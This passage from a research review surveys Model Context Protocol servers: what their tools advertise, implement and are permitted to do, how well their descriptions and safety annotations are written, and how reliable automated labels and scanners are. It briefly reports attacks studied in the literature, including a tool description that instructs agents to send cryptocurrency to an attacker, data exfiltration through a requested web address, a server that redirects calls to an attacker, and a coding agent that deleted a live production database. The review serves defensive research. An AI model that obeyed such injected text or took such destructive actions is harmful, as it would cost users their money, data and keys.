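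Early edits probably add to the difference. Kraishan found that, among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so at least half changed within a day of publication. Snapshots taken about every 18 hours can miss such edits, but the version history keeps them.

The word "silent" also makes these changes sound more alarming than they are. Kraishan applies it to any change in meaning or destination that leaves the identifiers the same, including any new description. Servers with a new description make up about 90% of the silent group, and some may only have corrected a typo. A move to a different host is more serious because it sends an agent's requests to another machine, although Kraishan considers most of the 370 moves routine.

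Liu and colleagues measured changes to the tools themselves, which neither set of figures covers, by comparing the first and latest releases of 515 servers on npm. Of the tools in the first releases, 32.5% had changed and another 22.1% were gone. The servers averaged 18 releases each, so their developers were unusually active, and these rates are probably too high for a typical listed server. The result still suggests that a server's tools can change a good deal while its registry description stays the same.

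A user's configuration file may not record such changes either. The invented entry for the notes server names `@example/notes-server` without a version number, so `npx` can fetch a newer release with different tools while Ana's file stays the same. Researchers can record the exact version of a local package, but they may still be unable to repeat a survey later. Liu and colleagues found that old releases often failed because software they depended on had changed. A remote server usually has no old release to download, so researchers need to save its tool list on the day they survey it.

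## What published tools let an agent do

Researchers who survey MCP tools mean different things by "capability". The advertised capability is what the server's author states in the README or in the tool's name, description and input schema. The implemented capability is what the server's code can do when an agent calls the tool. The permitted capability is what the running server can do with the folders, network addresses, accounts and keys it can access.

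What a tool lets an agent do can differ widely from what its author advertises. Li and Gao found a server advertised for drawing charts that passes the chart specification straight to `eval`, a function that runs text as program code. The tool will therefore run whatever code arrives in that argument, and the possible damage depends on what the running server can access.

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tested how much permissions matter by writing a malicious server and running it under three sets of restrictions. The server tries to steal an SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. With the user's normal permissions, it read the key and sent it out. Without network access, it read the key but couldn't send it. In a full sandbox, it couldn't read the key. The researchers write that most servers run with few or no restrictions in practice.

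### Tools that are hard to classify

The notes server from the invented configuration is set up to use one folder, and its `delete_note` tool is advertised as deleting notes in that folder. If the code checks that every path lies inside the folder, the implemented capability is equally narrow. If the programmer forgot the check, an agent can delete any file that Ana's account can delete. A container that exposes only the notes folder would limit deletion to that folder even with the faulty code. Researchers who record only whether a server can delete files treat these cases alike.

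If a browser is logged in to a shop with a saved card, an agent can buy things using a tool that opens pages, clicks and types. Payment may appear nowhere in the tool's description or code. In that case it is only a permitted capability, and examining the published server won't reveal it.

Web search tools are read-only, but they can still leak data because they send the agent's queries to a search company. If a query includes a patient's name, the company receives it. Tools that fetch web pages can also leak data. Bühler and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent reads a file and then requests a web address that contains the file's text, so whoever runs that website receives the text.

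### How Stein sorts tools

Stein classifies advertised capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives each tool's name, description and input schema, along with a summary of its server, and assigns the tool to one of 11 functions. These fall into three types. Perception tools gather data, reasoning tools process it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Stein also labels each server as narrow-purpose, if it works in a fixed setting such as one company's service, or general-purpose, if it opens an unconstrained setting such as the web or a whole computer. Stein gives an example of each combination:

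| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets (Ticketmaster) | Work through biomedical research questions (BioMCP) | Send cryptocurrency (Coinbase) |
| General-purpose | Search the internet (DuckDuckGo) | Check any website for accessibility (A11Y) | Control a computer with mouse clicks (Desktop Commander) |

Claude has to choose a single function for each tool, or "None" if the case is unclear, so a tool that can both look up and delete records gets only one label. Tools that manage an agent's memory count as reasoning, although saving a memory usually means writing to a file or database. Stein gives `read_file` as an example of perception, but the instructions to Claude list "file operations" under action, so some tools that only read files may count as action tools.

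The general-purpose label is assigned to a whole server, so it applies to every tool on that server. This makes sense for a browser server, where every tool works on the open web, but less sense for a server that combines a web browser with a tool for one company's calendar.

Stein also rates the stakes of tools, but indirectly. Claude matches each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and the tool takes its score from the occupations that involve the task. The scores come from a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. A score below 50 out of 100 counts as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. Stein's examples include a server for testing software (low), one for building websites (medium) and one for trading on the MetaTrader platform (high).

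This score measures how consequential the job is, not the tool call. Stein notes that tools for medical occupations help with tasks such as image processing but do not authorize prescriptions, so a high score can overstate the stakes. The score can also understate them, since systems administration is rated medium-stakes even though a single command can erase a company's data. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent on Replit that deleted a live production database.

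### Shares of published tools

Of the 177,436 tools in Stein's dataset, 50.6% are for perception, 13.4% for reasoning and 36.0% for action. General-purpose servers provide 14.3% of the tools. The shares are quite different when measured by downloads.

The shares also change if one counts servers. At least one action tool is present on 11,174 of the 19,388 servers, or 57.6%. If action tools were spread at random among servers, the chance that a server with eight tools had at least one would be:

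1 − (1 − 0.36)⁸ ≈ 0.97

Action tools are missing from 42% of the servers. Some of these servers offer only a few tools of any kind, but action tools are probably also concentrated on certain servers, while many others are built just to look things up. General-purpose servers make up about 21% of servers but only 14.3% of tools. They average roughly six tools each, compared with ten for narrow-purpose servers. A few tools for clicking, typing and running commands can be enough to operate a whole computer, while a server for one company's service often has a separate tool for each thing the service does. The number of tools on a server is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can do with it.

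Of the tools, 67% support software development and other IT tasks. Another 18% support business management, finance and customer service, and 5% support scientific research. Web search is one of the main clusters in the IT category, so a search tool can count as IT even if a historian uses it.

Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations. Finance is the main exception, with many more action tools than other high-stakes fields. Stein also found servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and writing legal documents, but relatively few high-stakes servers outside finance come from registered companies. Across occupations, stakes explain only about 3% of the variation in the number of action tools.

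### Looking for capabilities in code

Two surveys estimate how many servers contain code for particular capabilities. Guo and colleagues scanned their 8,060 servers for calls to functions on a list of sensitive operations, such as running a system command. They found at least one such call in 4,095 servers, or 50.8%. Their introduction gives a figure of 11.2%, which doesn't match the scan results.

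Bühler and colleagues started with the 300 servers on PulseMCP with the most GitHub stars and could use 296 of them. A language model examined each server's code and documentation five times, each time listing the capabilities the server needed from a fixed vocabulary. A second model merged the five lists.

| | Guo and colleagues | Bühler and colleagues | Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 8,060 from six directories | 296 most-starred | 19,388 from GitHub and Smithery |
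| Kind of capability | Implemented | Implemented, partly from documentation | Advertised |
| File access | Below the network figure | 74.1% read, 49.3% write | No server count |
| Command execution | About 1,410 (17.5%) | Small minority | No server count |
| Network access | More than 2,700 (about 34%) | 83.1% | No server count |
| Payment | Not measured | Not measured | 1,578 (8.1%) |

The two code surveys measured what a server can do, which is broader than what its tools let an agent choose to do. For example, a weather server that reads its settings from a file at startup has file access, but an agent can't use that access to open a document. This difference probably affects many servers, since Bühler and colleagues found that 79.6% read environment variables, which programs commonly use to hold settings and keys.

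It would be better to examine the code behind each tool separately, as Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Agent Smith in Action*. They collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and traced all but 10.7% of the tools to the functions that carry them out. A language model then labeled operations such as file reads, file writes, network requests and commands in the code that each tool uses. But they report suspected security flaws, not how many tools perform each operation. Their 27,123 reports can't be used as that count, because a tool that runs commands safely may appear in no report, while one with several flaws may appear in several. Counting their labels by tool would fill much of the gap.

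### File access

The two code surveys differ widely on file access. Bühler and colleagues found that 74.1% of popular servers need to read files and 49.3% need to write them. Guo and colleagues also scanned for file operations but describe network requests as by far the most common match, so file operations must appear in fewer than about a third of the servers they scanned.

Part of the difference could be real, since popular servers may do more than typical ones. The methods can also err in opposite directions. A fixed list of function names misses any file operation written another way, while a language model that examines the whole project can include file access that the server doesn't need. When Bühler and colleagues asked developers to check the results, one replied that the server needed no permission to read files because it only contacted outside services.

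Even among popular servers, probably fewer than 74.1% let an agent open a file of its choice, because that figure includes servers that read files only for their own purposes. The same problem applies to writing, since a server can create logs or temporary files without offering a tool for editing documents. Neither survey separates the file access a server needs to run from the access it gives the agent.

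The figures also don't show how far the access extends, which depends on each user's settings. For example, the restrictions that Bühler and colleagues designed require a user to name a folder and choose whether the server may write to it.

### Command execution

A server that can run system commands can potentially do anything its user can do from a command line. Guo and colleagues found calls that run system commands in about 1,410 servers and, counted separately, functions such as `eval` in 1,482. Some servers have both, so the number with at least one is between 1,482 and about 2,892, or 18% to 36% of the total.

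Many of these servers may not offer an agent a command line. A server for the version-control program Git might run `git log` and let the agent choose only the number of entries to show. Another might run commands only in an installation script that no tool uses. Zha and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns, on 100 servers. They could reproduce only 27 of the 141 flaws it reported, partly because it flagged calls that were unreachable or tightly constrained.

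A server can also let an agent do something its author never meant to offer, as with the chart server that runs its input as code. A search for advertised shell tools would miss that server, while a code scan would find it but couldn't show that the code execution was unintended. Li and Gao found exploitable flaws in 833 servers, but they didn't count how many servers intentionally offer file, command, network or payment tools.

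Even the type of capability assigned to a server can depend on which list of labels researchers use. Some servers in Bühler and colleagues' sample make phone calls or read text messages through an Android phone connected to the computer. When the team gave the language model Android's list of permissions, the model assigned phone permissions to these servers. The team considers those labels wrong because the servers work by sending commands to the phone, which counts as command execution in the team's own vocabulary.

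Stein's scheme has a category for running code, which includes command-line tools, but Stein breaks action tools down into these categories by downloads. Guo and colleagues' result is therefore the most useful of these counts for published servers, as long as it is read as the number of servers whose code contains command calls, not the number that offer a shell.

### Network access

Most of the popular servers contact other computers, as expected, since many exist to connect agents to online services. The 83.1% that Bühler and colleagues report is more plausible than the roughly 34% from Guo and colleagues, even allowing for the different samples. In their larger survey, Guo and colleagues matched a network function from their list in only 512 (16.6%) of the 3,087 Python servers. The example functions they give come from three Python libraries. If the full list is similar, it would miss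 servers that use other common libraries, such as `httpx`.

Neither survey can examine remote servers whose code is private. Network access matters most for these servers because every call sends the tool's arguments to the operator's computer, even when the tool is only a calculator. In Afsar's August count, about half of the servers in the official registry could only be used remotely.

Almost every server therefore needs some network access, so counting how many have it is a poor measure of risk. A server that can contact only one weather service is much safer than one that can contact any address. Bühler and colleagues showed the difference with a malicious Google Maps server that switches to an attacker's address when an agent asks for details of a place. When they allowed connections only to the real Google Maps address, the attack failed, although the server's advertised capability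 did not change.

### Payment

The counts for payment come from advertised capabilities. The code surveys have no payment category, and in code a payment through a service such as Stripe looks much like any other network request. Stein had Claude rate each server's payment autonomy from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments | Desktop Commander |
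| 1 | Show payment information | A server that reads bank balances and past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link | A server that makes a link for a customer to pay |
| 3 | Pay through another company | A server that uses Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly | A server that sends cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key it holds |

The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, when they made up 8.1% of the servers in the dataset. The total number of tools rose about 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to 177,436. Payment servers seem to have grown roughly in line with everything else, although comparing servers with tools is imprecise.

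It is unclear whether all 1,578 servers can move money. Stein's text describes them as having "payment execution capabilities," but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools. The caption's wording could include level 1 servers, which can only show information, and level 2 servers, which leave the payment to someone else.

The count of 1,578 also misses some servers through which an agent could pay, because it includes only those that their developers present as payment tools. Stein instructed Claude to score Desktop Commander 0 because payment is not its focus, although an agent that controls a whole computer can use any shop or banking site where its user is logged in. Stein also instructed Claude to give 0 to any server whose documentation is too poor to judge.

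The autonomy levels rank how directly a server can move money, not whether a person approves each payment. A level 4 transfer waits for the user's approval if the host asks for confirmation, and a level 3 payment through PayPal can go through without anyone seeing it first if the user has turned on auto-run. Stein likewise treats the autonomy of agents in general as depending on how someone configures the system, not on which tools it has.

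Restricting files and network addresses does little to control payments. In one test by Bühler and colleagues, the description of a server for telling the time contained instructions for agents to send cryptocurrency to an attacker's address. Their restrictions couldn't stop this because the separate wallet server had permission to make transfers. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients would help more, but researchers can't find these in a registry because they are settings in a user's wallet or account.

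### Why the percentages can't be averaged

It is tempting to combine the surveys into one estimate of how many MCP tools are powerful or dangerous. Another survey shows why this doesn't work. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, scanned 222 Python repositories on GitHub and found at least one known type of coding weakness in 191, or 86.0%. That figure could sit beside three others:

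| Figure | Share of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 36.0% (Stein) | 177,436 tools | Advertised action |
| 50.8% (Guo and colleagues) | 8,060 servers | At least one sensitive call in the code |
| 83.1% (Bühler and colleagues) | 296 popular servers | Need for outgoing network access |
| 86.0% (Kumar and colleagues) | 222 Python repositories | At least one coding weakness |

The average is 64%, but it isn't the share of servers with any particular property, because it combines coding weaknesses, which are mistakes, with network access, which is often a server's whole purpose. A server in all four samples would also count four times.

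Studies of the same capability can report different figures if one counts tools and another counts servers. Suppose one server has nine tools that read data and one that deletes it, and a second server has a single tool that deletes data. Tools that delete data make up 18% of the tools (2 of 11), but 100% of the servers have one. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the tools are distributed among servers.

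Survey results also depend on the list of categories used. Bühler and colleagues repeated the same analysis of the 296 servers with Android's permissions in place of their own vocabulary, and the share that needed to read files fell from 74.1% to 50.3%. Android's closest permission covers only external storage, so it isn't an exact equivalent. Since changing only the list can shift a result by about 24 percentage points, differences between separate surveys are weak evidence that the servers themselves differ.

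A comparison on one random sample would be more useful than an average. The 195 servers that started in Afsar's test would suit this because researchers have both their live tool lists and their published packages. For each tool, they could record what its author advertises and what its code does, then report how often the two differ. The comparison would still not cover permissions, because those depend on the person who installs the server.

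### How many tools a server offers

Afsar's 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, with a mean of 14.2 and a median of 8 per server. About one server in twenty had 46 tools or more, and the largest had 300.

The larger surveys found lower averages, at 9.2 tools per server for Stein and 8.9 for Zha and colleagues, possibly because of how and when the data were collected. Afsar asked running servers for their complete tool lists, while Stein extracted tools from READMEs, which may describe only the main ones. Zha and colleagues used code collected more than a year before Afsar's test, and servers may have gained tools since then. Afsar's average also depends heavily on a few very large servers. Without the two largest, which had 300 and 122 tools, it would be about 12.

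Calculating percentages over tools rather than servers gives large servers a great deal of weight. One server in Afsar's sample has 300 tools, as many as 37 servers of median size. It accounts for 11% of all tools in the sample, so the share of action tools could change by up to 11 percentage points depending on how many of that server's tools are action tools.

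## What tool descriptions and safety annotations tell the model

A model chooses a tool and fills in the call without seeing the code, so it relies on the server author's description of the tool. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited tool descriptions and made the edited tools compete with tools that had their original descriptions. With some edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. The wording of published descriptions can therefore affect what agents do, even when the code stays the same.

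### Valid, complete and truthful

Studies of tool descriptions measure validity, completeness and truthfulness, which are easy to confuse. An input schema is valid if it follows JSON Schema, the format that MCP uses. A description is complete if it gives the model what it needs to choose the tool and fill in the call. It is truthful if it matches what the code does and omits no important effects.

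Suppose the author of the invented notes server had written the deletion tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "clean_note",
  "description": "Cleans up a note.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

Ana asks her agent to clean up her budget note because the headings are a mess. The server also has a `format_note` tool, but `clean_note` is closer to her words, so the agent could easily choose it and delete her budget. A better entry for the same code would be:

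```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Permanently delete one note. This cannot be undone. Use only when the user asks for deletion. To fix headings or spacing, use format_note.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Path inside the notes folder, e.g. 2026/budget.md"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
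  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

This text gives the agent good reason to choose `format_note`. A third author might falsely write that the tool fixes a note's headings and leaves its text unchanged, which would be detailed enough for the agent to act on.

| Description of code that deletes a note | Valid schema | Complete | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
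| Cleans up a note | Yes | No | Too vague to judge |
| Permanently deletes a note, with advice on when to use it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixes the headings and leaves the text unchanged | Yes | Looks complete | No |

Invalid schemas are rare among servers that start. None of the 2,766 tools in Afsar's random draw had a missing schema, an invalid type or a malformed list of properties. Tools on the same server usually share an author and a development kit, so it is safer to treat this as 195 servers without an error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5% of servers.

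*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 16 issues in which developers declared or registered a tool incorrectly, including mistakes in the structure of the schema. Some of the servers that failed to start in Afsar's test could have had such errors.

A schema can also be valid but convey almost nothing. The Model Context Protocol specification allows `{ "type": "object" }`, which accepts any arguments. A schema checker would likewise pass both entries for the deletion tool, because it checks only their form, not whether a reader could understand them. Afsar's result is therefore compatible with studies that find defects in nearly every description.

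### Defects in 856 descriptions

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. It sets out a six-component standard for descriptions, based on Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, forum discussions and research papers. Hasan's 2025 survey of server code was a separate study.

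Three language models from different developers scored each component of every description from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded a defect, which they call a "smell", when a component's average score was below 3. For purpose, a 3 means the description has a basic explanation but lacks details of the tool's behavior or output, and a 2 means the explanation is vague or incomplete. The tool `airbnb_search` scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of 2.7, so its purpose counts as unclear.

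| Component | What the description should include | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Known constraints and cases where the tool fails | 89.8% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Parameters | What each argument means | 84.3% |
| Length | At least three or four sentences, more for complex tools | 79.1% |
| Examples | Sample uses | 77.9% |
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56% |

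Nearly all the descriptions (97.1%) had at least one defect. One example is PayPal's own `create_invoice` tool, which has the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A model can probably use it for a simple request, but the description leaves out whether the tool also sends the invoice and whether calling it twice creates two invoices.

The 97.1% is high partly because a tool has to pass on every component. A tool that returns the current time hardly needs three sentences and an example. In a later test by the same team, removing the examples made no significant difference to agents' success. The 56% with an unclear purpose is more worrying, because a model can't choose well without knowing what a tool does. That figure includes borderline cases such as `airbnb_search`, which would have passed if one model had scored it a point higher.

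The servers came from four benchmark studies, not a random sample. Benchmark builders need servers that work, and those may have better descriptions than the average registry entry. Official organizations such as GitHub and Microsoft maintained 23 of the servers. The descriptions of these servers were not significantly better than those of the 80 community servers, but with so few official servers, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

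### What better descriptions gain and cost

Hasan and colleagues then tested whether better descriptions help agents. They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks in six areas and 202 tools on 18 real servers. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the descriptions to fill in the missing components. To keep the model from inventing examples, the researchers first tried each tool on at least two tasks, one that should succeed and one that should return an error or nothing, and gave the model the logs.

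| Model | Tasks solved, original text | Tasks solved, rewritten text | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

Across the four models, task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67.46%. More steps mean more calls to the model and higher costs. In one Google Maps task, an agent went from 9 steps to 19 with the rewritten text. It passed 10 of the task's 11 checks, up from 8, but still didn't complete the task.

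The evidence that rewritten descriptions help models solve more tasks is stronger than the evidence that they make models take more steps. The researchers ran both versions themselves only for Qwen3-Next. With the rewrites, that model solved 13 more of the 231 tasks, a statistically significant gain, and took 26% fewer steps. Its rewrites were shorter, without examples or explanations of the arguments, because longer ones might not have fit in its context window. For the first three models in the table, the researchers took the results with the original text from the MCP-Universe paper, so the increase in steps comes entirely from comparisons between two teams' test runs.

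With fuller tool descriptions, results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task area (16.67%), improved in 13 and stayed the same in six. One combination could not run. Three of the four declines correspond to the loss of a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 of 55 web search tasks instead of 15, but the researchers had also replaced the benchmark's search server. These declines are weak evidence that fuller descriptions do harm. The gains in finance are more convincing because all four models improved there, by 15 to 32.5 points.

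Adding more text doesn't always help, though. In finance, GPT-4.1 solved 67.5% of tasks when the descriptions contained only purpose and guidelines, and 57.5% with the full rewrites. For a stock-price tool, the guidelines included a useful instruction to set the end date a day later than expected, while the limitations included the puzzling remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability." The finance difference was only four tasks out of 40, so it could be chance, and GPT-4.1 did best with the full rewrites on navigation tasks.

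### Which tool the model picks

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang and colleagues studied a much larger set of 10,831 servers, collected in March 2025. GPT-4o-mini compared tool descriptions with the code and listed the problems it noticed. The researchers sorted these into 18 types of defect under four qualities. They then tested how much each quality affects which tool a model chooses:

| Quality | Most common defect | Cases | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
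|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Repeated tool name | 7,894 | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | Wrong meaning for an argument | 3,449 | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details | 2,904 | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The case counts are hard to convert to percentages. Wang and colleagues report that repeated names affect about 73% of the collection. That figure treats each case as a server, but elsewhere they call the cases tools. They also labeled the programming language of 2,436 of the 10,831 servers "Invalid," so they may not have been able to read the tools on every server.

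A repeated name isn't always a defect either. The specification calls for unique names only within a server and suggests that hosts add a server identifier when names clash. Two servers that both have a `read_file` tool can confuse an agent only if a user installs both.

The two studies of defects also differ widely on how many tools lack advice about when to use them. Wang and colleagues counted 2,972 cases, which would be 27% of the collection if each case were a server. Hasan and colleagues found that 89.3% of tools had missing or poor guidelines. Much of the difference is probably due to method, because the models in Hasan and colleagues' study had to score guidelines for every tool, whereas GPT-4o-mini, used by Wang and colleagues, only listed the problems it noticed.

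For the selection test, Wang and colleagues wrote several descriptions for each of ten types of server, kept the code unchanged, and sent GPT-4o-mini 1,000 requests. They gave the tools random identifiers so that names could not influence the choice. Describing functionality clearly had the largest effect on selection, at 11.6 percentage points, rising to 14.2 points for short requests such as "Read file." For detailed requests, accuracy mattered about as much as clear functionality. Wang and colleagues report the 1.5-point effect of conciseness as statistically significant, but with 1,000 requests a gap that small could easily be chance.

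In a second test, the model chose among five real servers that did the same job. The researchers rewrote the description of one server in each of ten such groups, and the model chose the rewritten one 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They didn't compare this with how often the model chose the same servers under their original descriptions, so it may already have favored some of them.

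Both tests measured which tool the model chose, not whether the tool was better. As with the edits by Faghih and colleagues, a developer can attract more calls by changing only the text. A malicious developer can do this too, so a clear and detailed description is not a sign that a server is safe.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A tool description can pass a completeness checklist and still be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for such errors in 2,214 Python servers. Their program collects the code each tool uses, then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description matches the code and, separately, whether it conflicts with the code. If the two answers contradict each other, the program asks the model to decide which is right.

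Of 19,200 tools, 1,907 (9.93%) had a description that didn't match the code. Among the 17,030 tools that the program could check, the share was 11.2%. Mismatches appeared on 35% of the servers, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of all mismatches. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that promised more than the code could do. This may waste an agent's time but is usually less dangerous than a hidden effect. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of mismatches, or about 2.8% of the tools checked. In one example from the researchers' classification, a tool that searches local files by name also uploads the user's query, and a model can't learn of the upload from the description.

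The mismatches that Shi and colleagues count include both false descriptions and descriptions too vague to show what a tool does, such as "Process local files." Their 9.93% therefore includes some of the incomplete descriptions that Hasan and colleagues looked for, and the share of false descriptions is lower.

Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. If a developer doesn't write one, the Python development kit uses the comment at the top of the tool's function, or leaves the description empty if there is no comment. In Afsar's sample of running npm servers, only 7 of 2,766 tools lacked a description. The difference could come from the different development kits, or from Afsar's exclusion of servers that don't start.

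### Missing safety annotations

Safety annotations mainly inform the host, not the model. By default, the protocol treats a tool without annotations as one that can change things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems.

The vague `clean_note` entry has no annotations, so a host that follows the defaults should ask Ana before running it. But the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in March that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, and that none showed annotations in approval prompts. Ana might see only a request to run `clean_note` on her budget, which is what she thinks she asked for.

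Afsar found no annotations on 1,626 of the 2,766 tools in the random draw, or 58.8%, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set. Well-known servers plausibly have more annotations, since the hand-picked set included reference servers meant as examples for other developers. However, the hand-picked figure comes from about 200 tools on at most 16 servers, so the 17.3-point gap is uncertain.

The figure from the random draw is also less precise than 2,766 tools would suggest. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. Developers in this sample seem to have decided whether to add annotations once for the whole server, so the evidence consists of 194 decisions. However, an earlier run by Afsar found four servers with annotations on only some tools.

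Of the servers, 62.9% had no annotations, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 69%. Of the 2,766 tools, 58.8% had none. Treating the tools as independent would give an interval of less than two points either way, which would be misleadingly narrow because a single server has 300 of them. Leaving out that server would change the share to 65.9% if it has annotations, or 53.8% if it doesn't.

A single publisher can have an even larger effect. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) requested tool lists from every remote server in the official registry in July 2026 and received 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers. Only 26.0% of the tools had no annotations, but one publisher accounted for 45% of all the tools and filled in all four hints on every one of its own. Without that publisher, 47.2% of the tools had no annotations.

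A hint may add little even when it is present. `destructiveHint` has no meaning for a read-only tool, yet 52.8% of the tools had that hint and were also labeled read-only. Only 12.9% had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were marked as able to destroy data. The last two figures barely change when the dominant publisher is excluded.

The 3.1% leaves out destructive tools that had no hint or a false one, so it is not an estimate of how many tools can destroy data. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so they could not check the hints against what the tools do. Their sample also excludes the 4,318 servers they could not connect to.

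### What a test with polished descriptions misses

An agent could do well on a safety test that uses only polished tool descriptions and still be dangerous when descriptions are unclear. Most capable models would probably leave Ana's budget alone if they saw the good entry for `delete_note`. Testing with `clean_note` would show whether the agent asks what the tool does, tries a safer tool first or deletes the note.

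Polished text also keeps test designers from seeing how an agent reacts when a tool does something unexpected. If a tool described as a formatter deletes a note, a careful agent would stop and tell the user, while a careless one might run the tool on ten more notes. If the designers also fill in every annotation correctly, they can't learn whether the host asks for confirmation when annotations are missing.

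Better tool descriptions helped Qwen3-Next solve more ordinary tasks, and they could help an agent complete harmful ones too. A test that uses polished descriptions could therefore overstate an agent's ability to carry out harmful requests, as well as understate how often it causes accidents.

Running each test case with both the published and the rewritten description, while keeping the code, permissions and request the same, would show how much the result depends on the wording. Hasan and colleagues built software that makes this practical by swapping the descriptions a model receives without changing the server. A third version with a deliberately false description would test whether the agent checks what a tool has done before using it again.

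## How often automated classifications are wrong

Because there are tens of thousands of servers to label, researchers use language models and pattern matchers for most of the labeling, then check a small sample by hand. Some errors cancel out. If a model labels ten action tools as perception tools and ten perception tools as action tools, the share of each type is still correct. But if it labels 20 harmless tools as payment tools when there are only 20 real ones, the count of payment tools doubles.

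### Checking Stein's labels

The simplest check is to have people label the same items and count how often they agree with the model. Agreement can look high just because one label is very common. Suppose Claude and a person each mark 10 of 100 servers as payment servers, but only 5 servers are marked by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement rate is 90%.

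Kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two labelers who each marked 10% of servers at random would agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). With an observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Stein recruited 14 people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning, who labeled items without seeing Claude's answers. Eight of them labeled 100 tools each and six labeled 100 servers each. The last column shows how often someone who always chose the most common label would agree with Claude across the full dataset:

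| Label | Agreement with Claude | Kappa | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action (tools) | 81% | 0.7 | 51% |
| Work domain (tools) | 74% | 0.57 | 67% |
| Narrow-purpose or general-purpose (servers) | 72% | 0.3 | 79% |
| Payment autonomy, 0 to 4 (servers) | 83% | 0.42 | About 92% |

The shares of perception and action tools, 50.6% and 36.0%, are the most reliable of Stein's capability figures. Their order would reverse only if a net of more than 7.3% of all tools moved from perception to action. That is possible with 19% disagreement, but only if most of the errors were action tools misclassified as perception tools.

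The general-purpose share, 14.3% of tools, is much less certain. People's labels matched Claude's less often than they would have if people had labeled every server narrow-purpose. The count of 1,578 payment servers is also uncertain, despite the 83% agreement, because a random sample of 100 servers would contain only about eight payment servers, too few to show how reliably Claude recognizes them. The stakes ratings depend on matching tools to specific work tasks, and at that level of detail Claude and GPT-5 agreed less than 70% of the time.

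It is also unclear what some of the kappas measure. Stein calls one "human-human," so it may show how well the people agreed with each other rather than with Claude. All of these checks test only whether Claude read the descriptions as people would, so if a description is false, Claude and the person can agree and both be wrong.

### What happens when people check scanner alerts

Researchers usually report a security scanner's precision, the share of its alerts that identify real problems. Recall is the share of real problems it finds. If a scanner flags 20 servers, 10 of them correctly, and misses 30 other vulnerable ones, its precision is 50% and its recall is 25%.

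Chen and colleagues ran existing scanners on MCPZoo, their large collection of servers. They report that the scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but that fewer than half of the alerts they sampled were real. The scanners also gave inconsistent results.

The precision applies to alerts and the 96.89% to servers, so halving the 96.89% would not give the share of servers with a real problem. If each flagged server had one alert, fewer than half of all servers would have a real problem. But if each flagged server had five alerts, and every alert had an independent 50% chance of being real, 97% of the flagged servers would have at least one real problem. Estimating the share of risky servers would require checking all the alerts for a random sample of servers.

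Zha and colleagues compared five scanners, including their own SCAN-MCP, on the same 100 servers. They counted a report as confirmed only if they could reproduce the problem in an isolated environment:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
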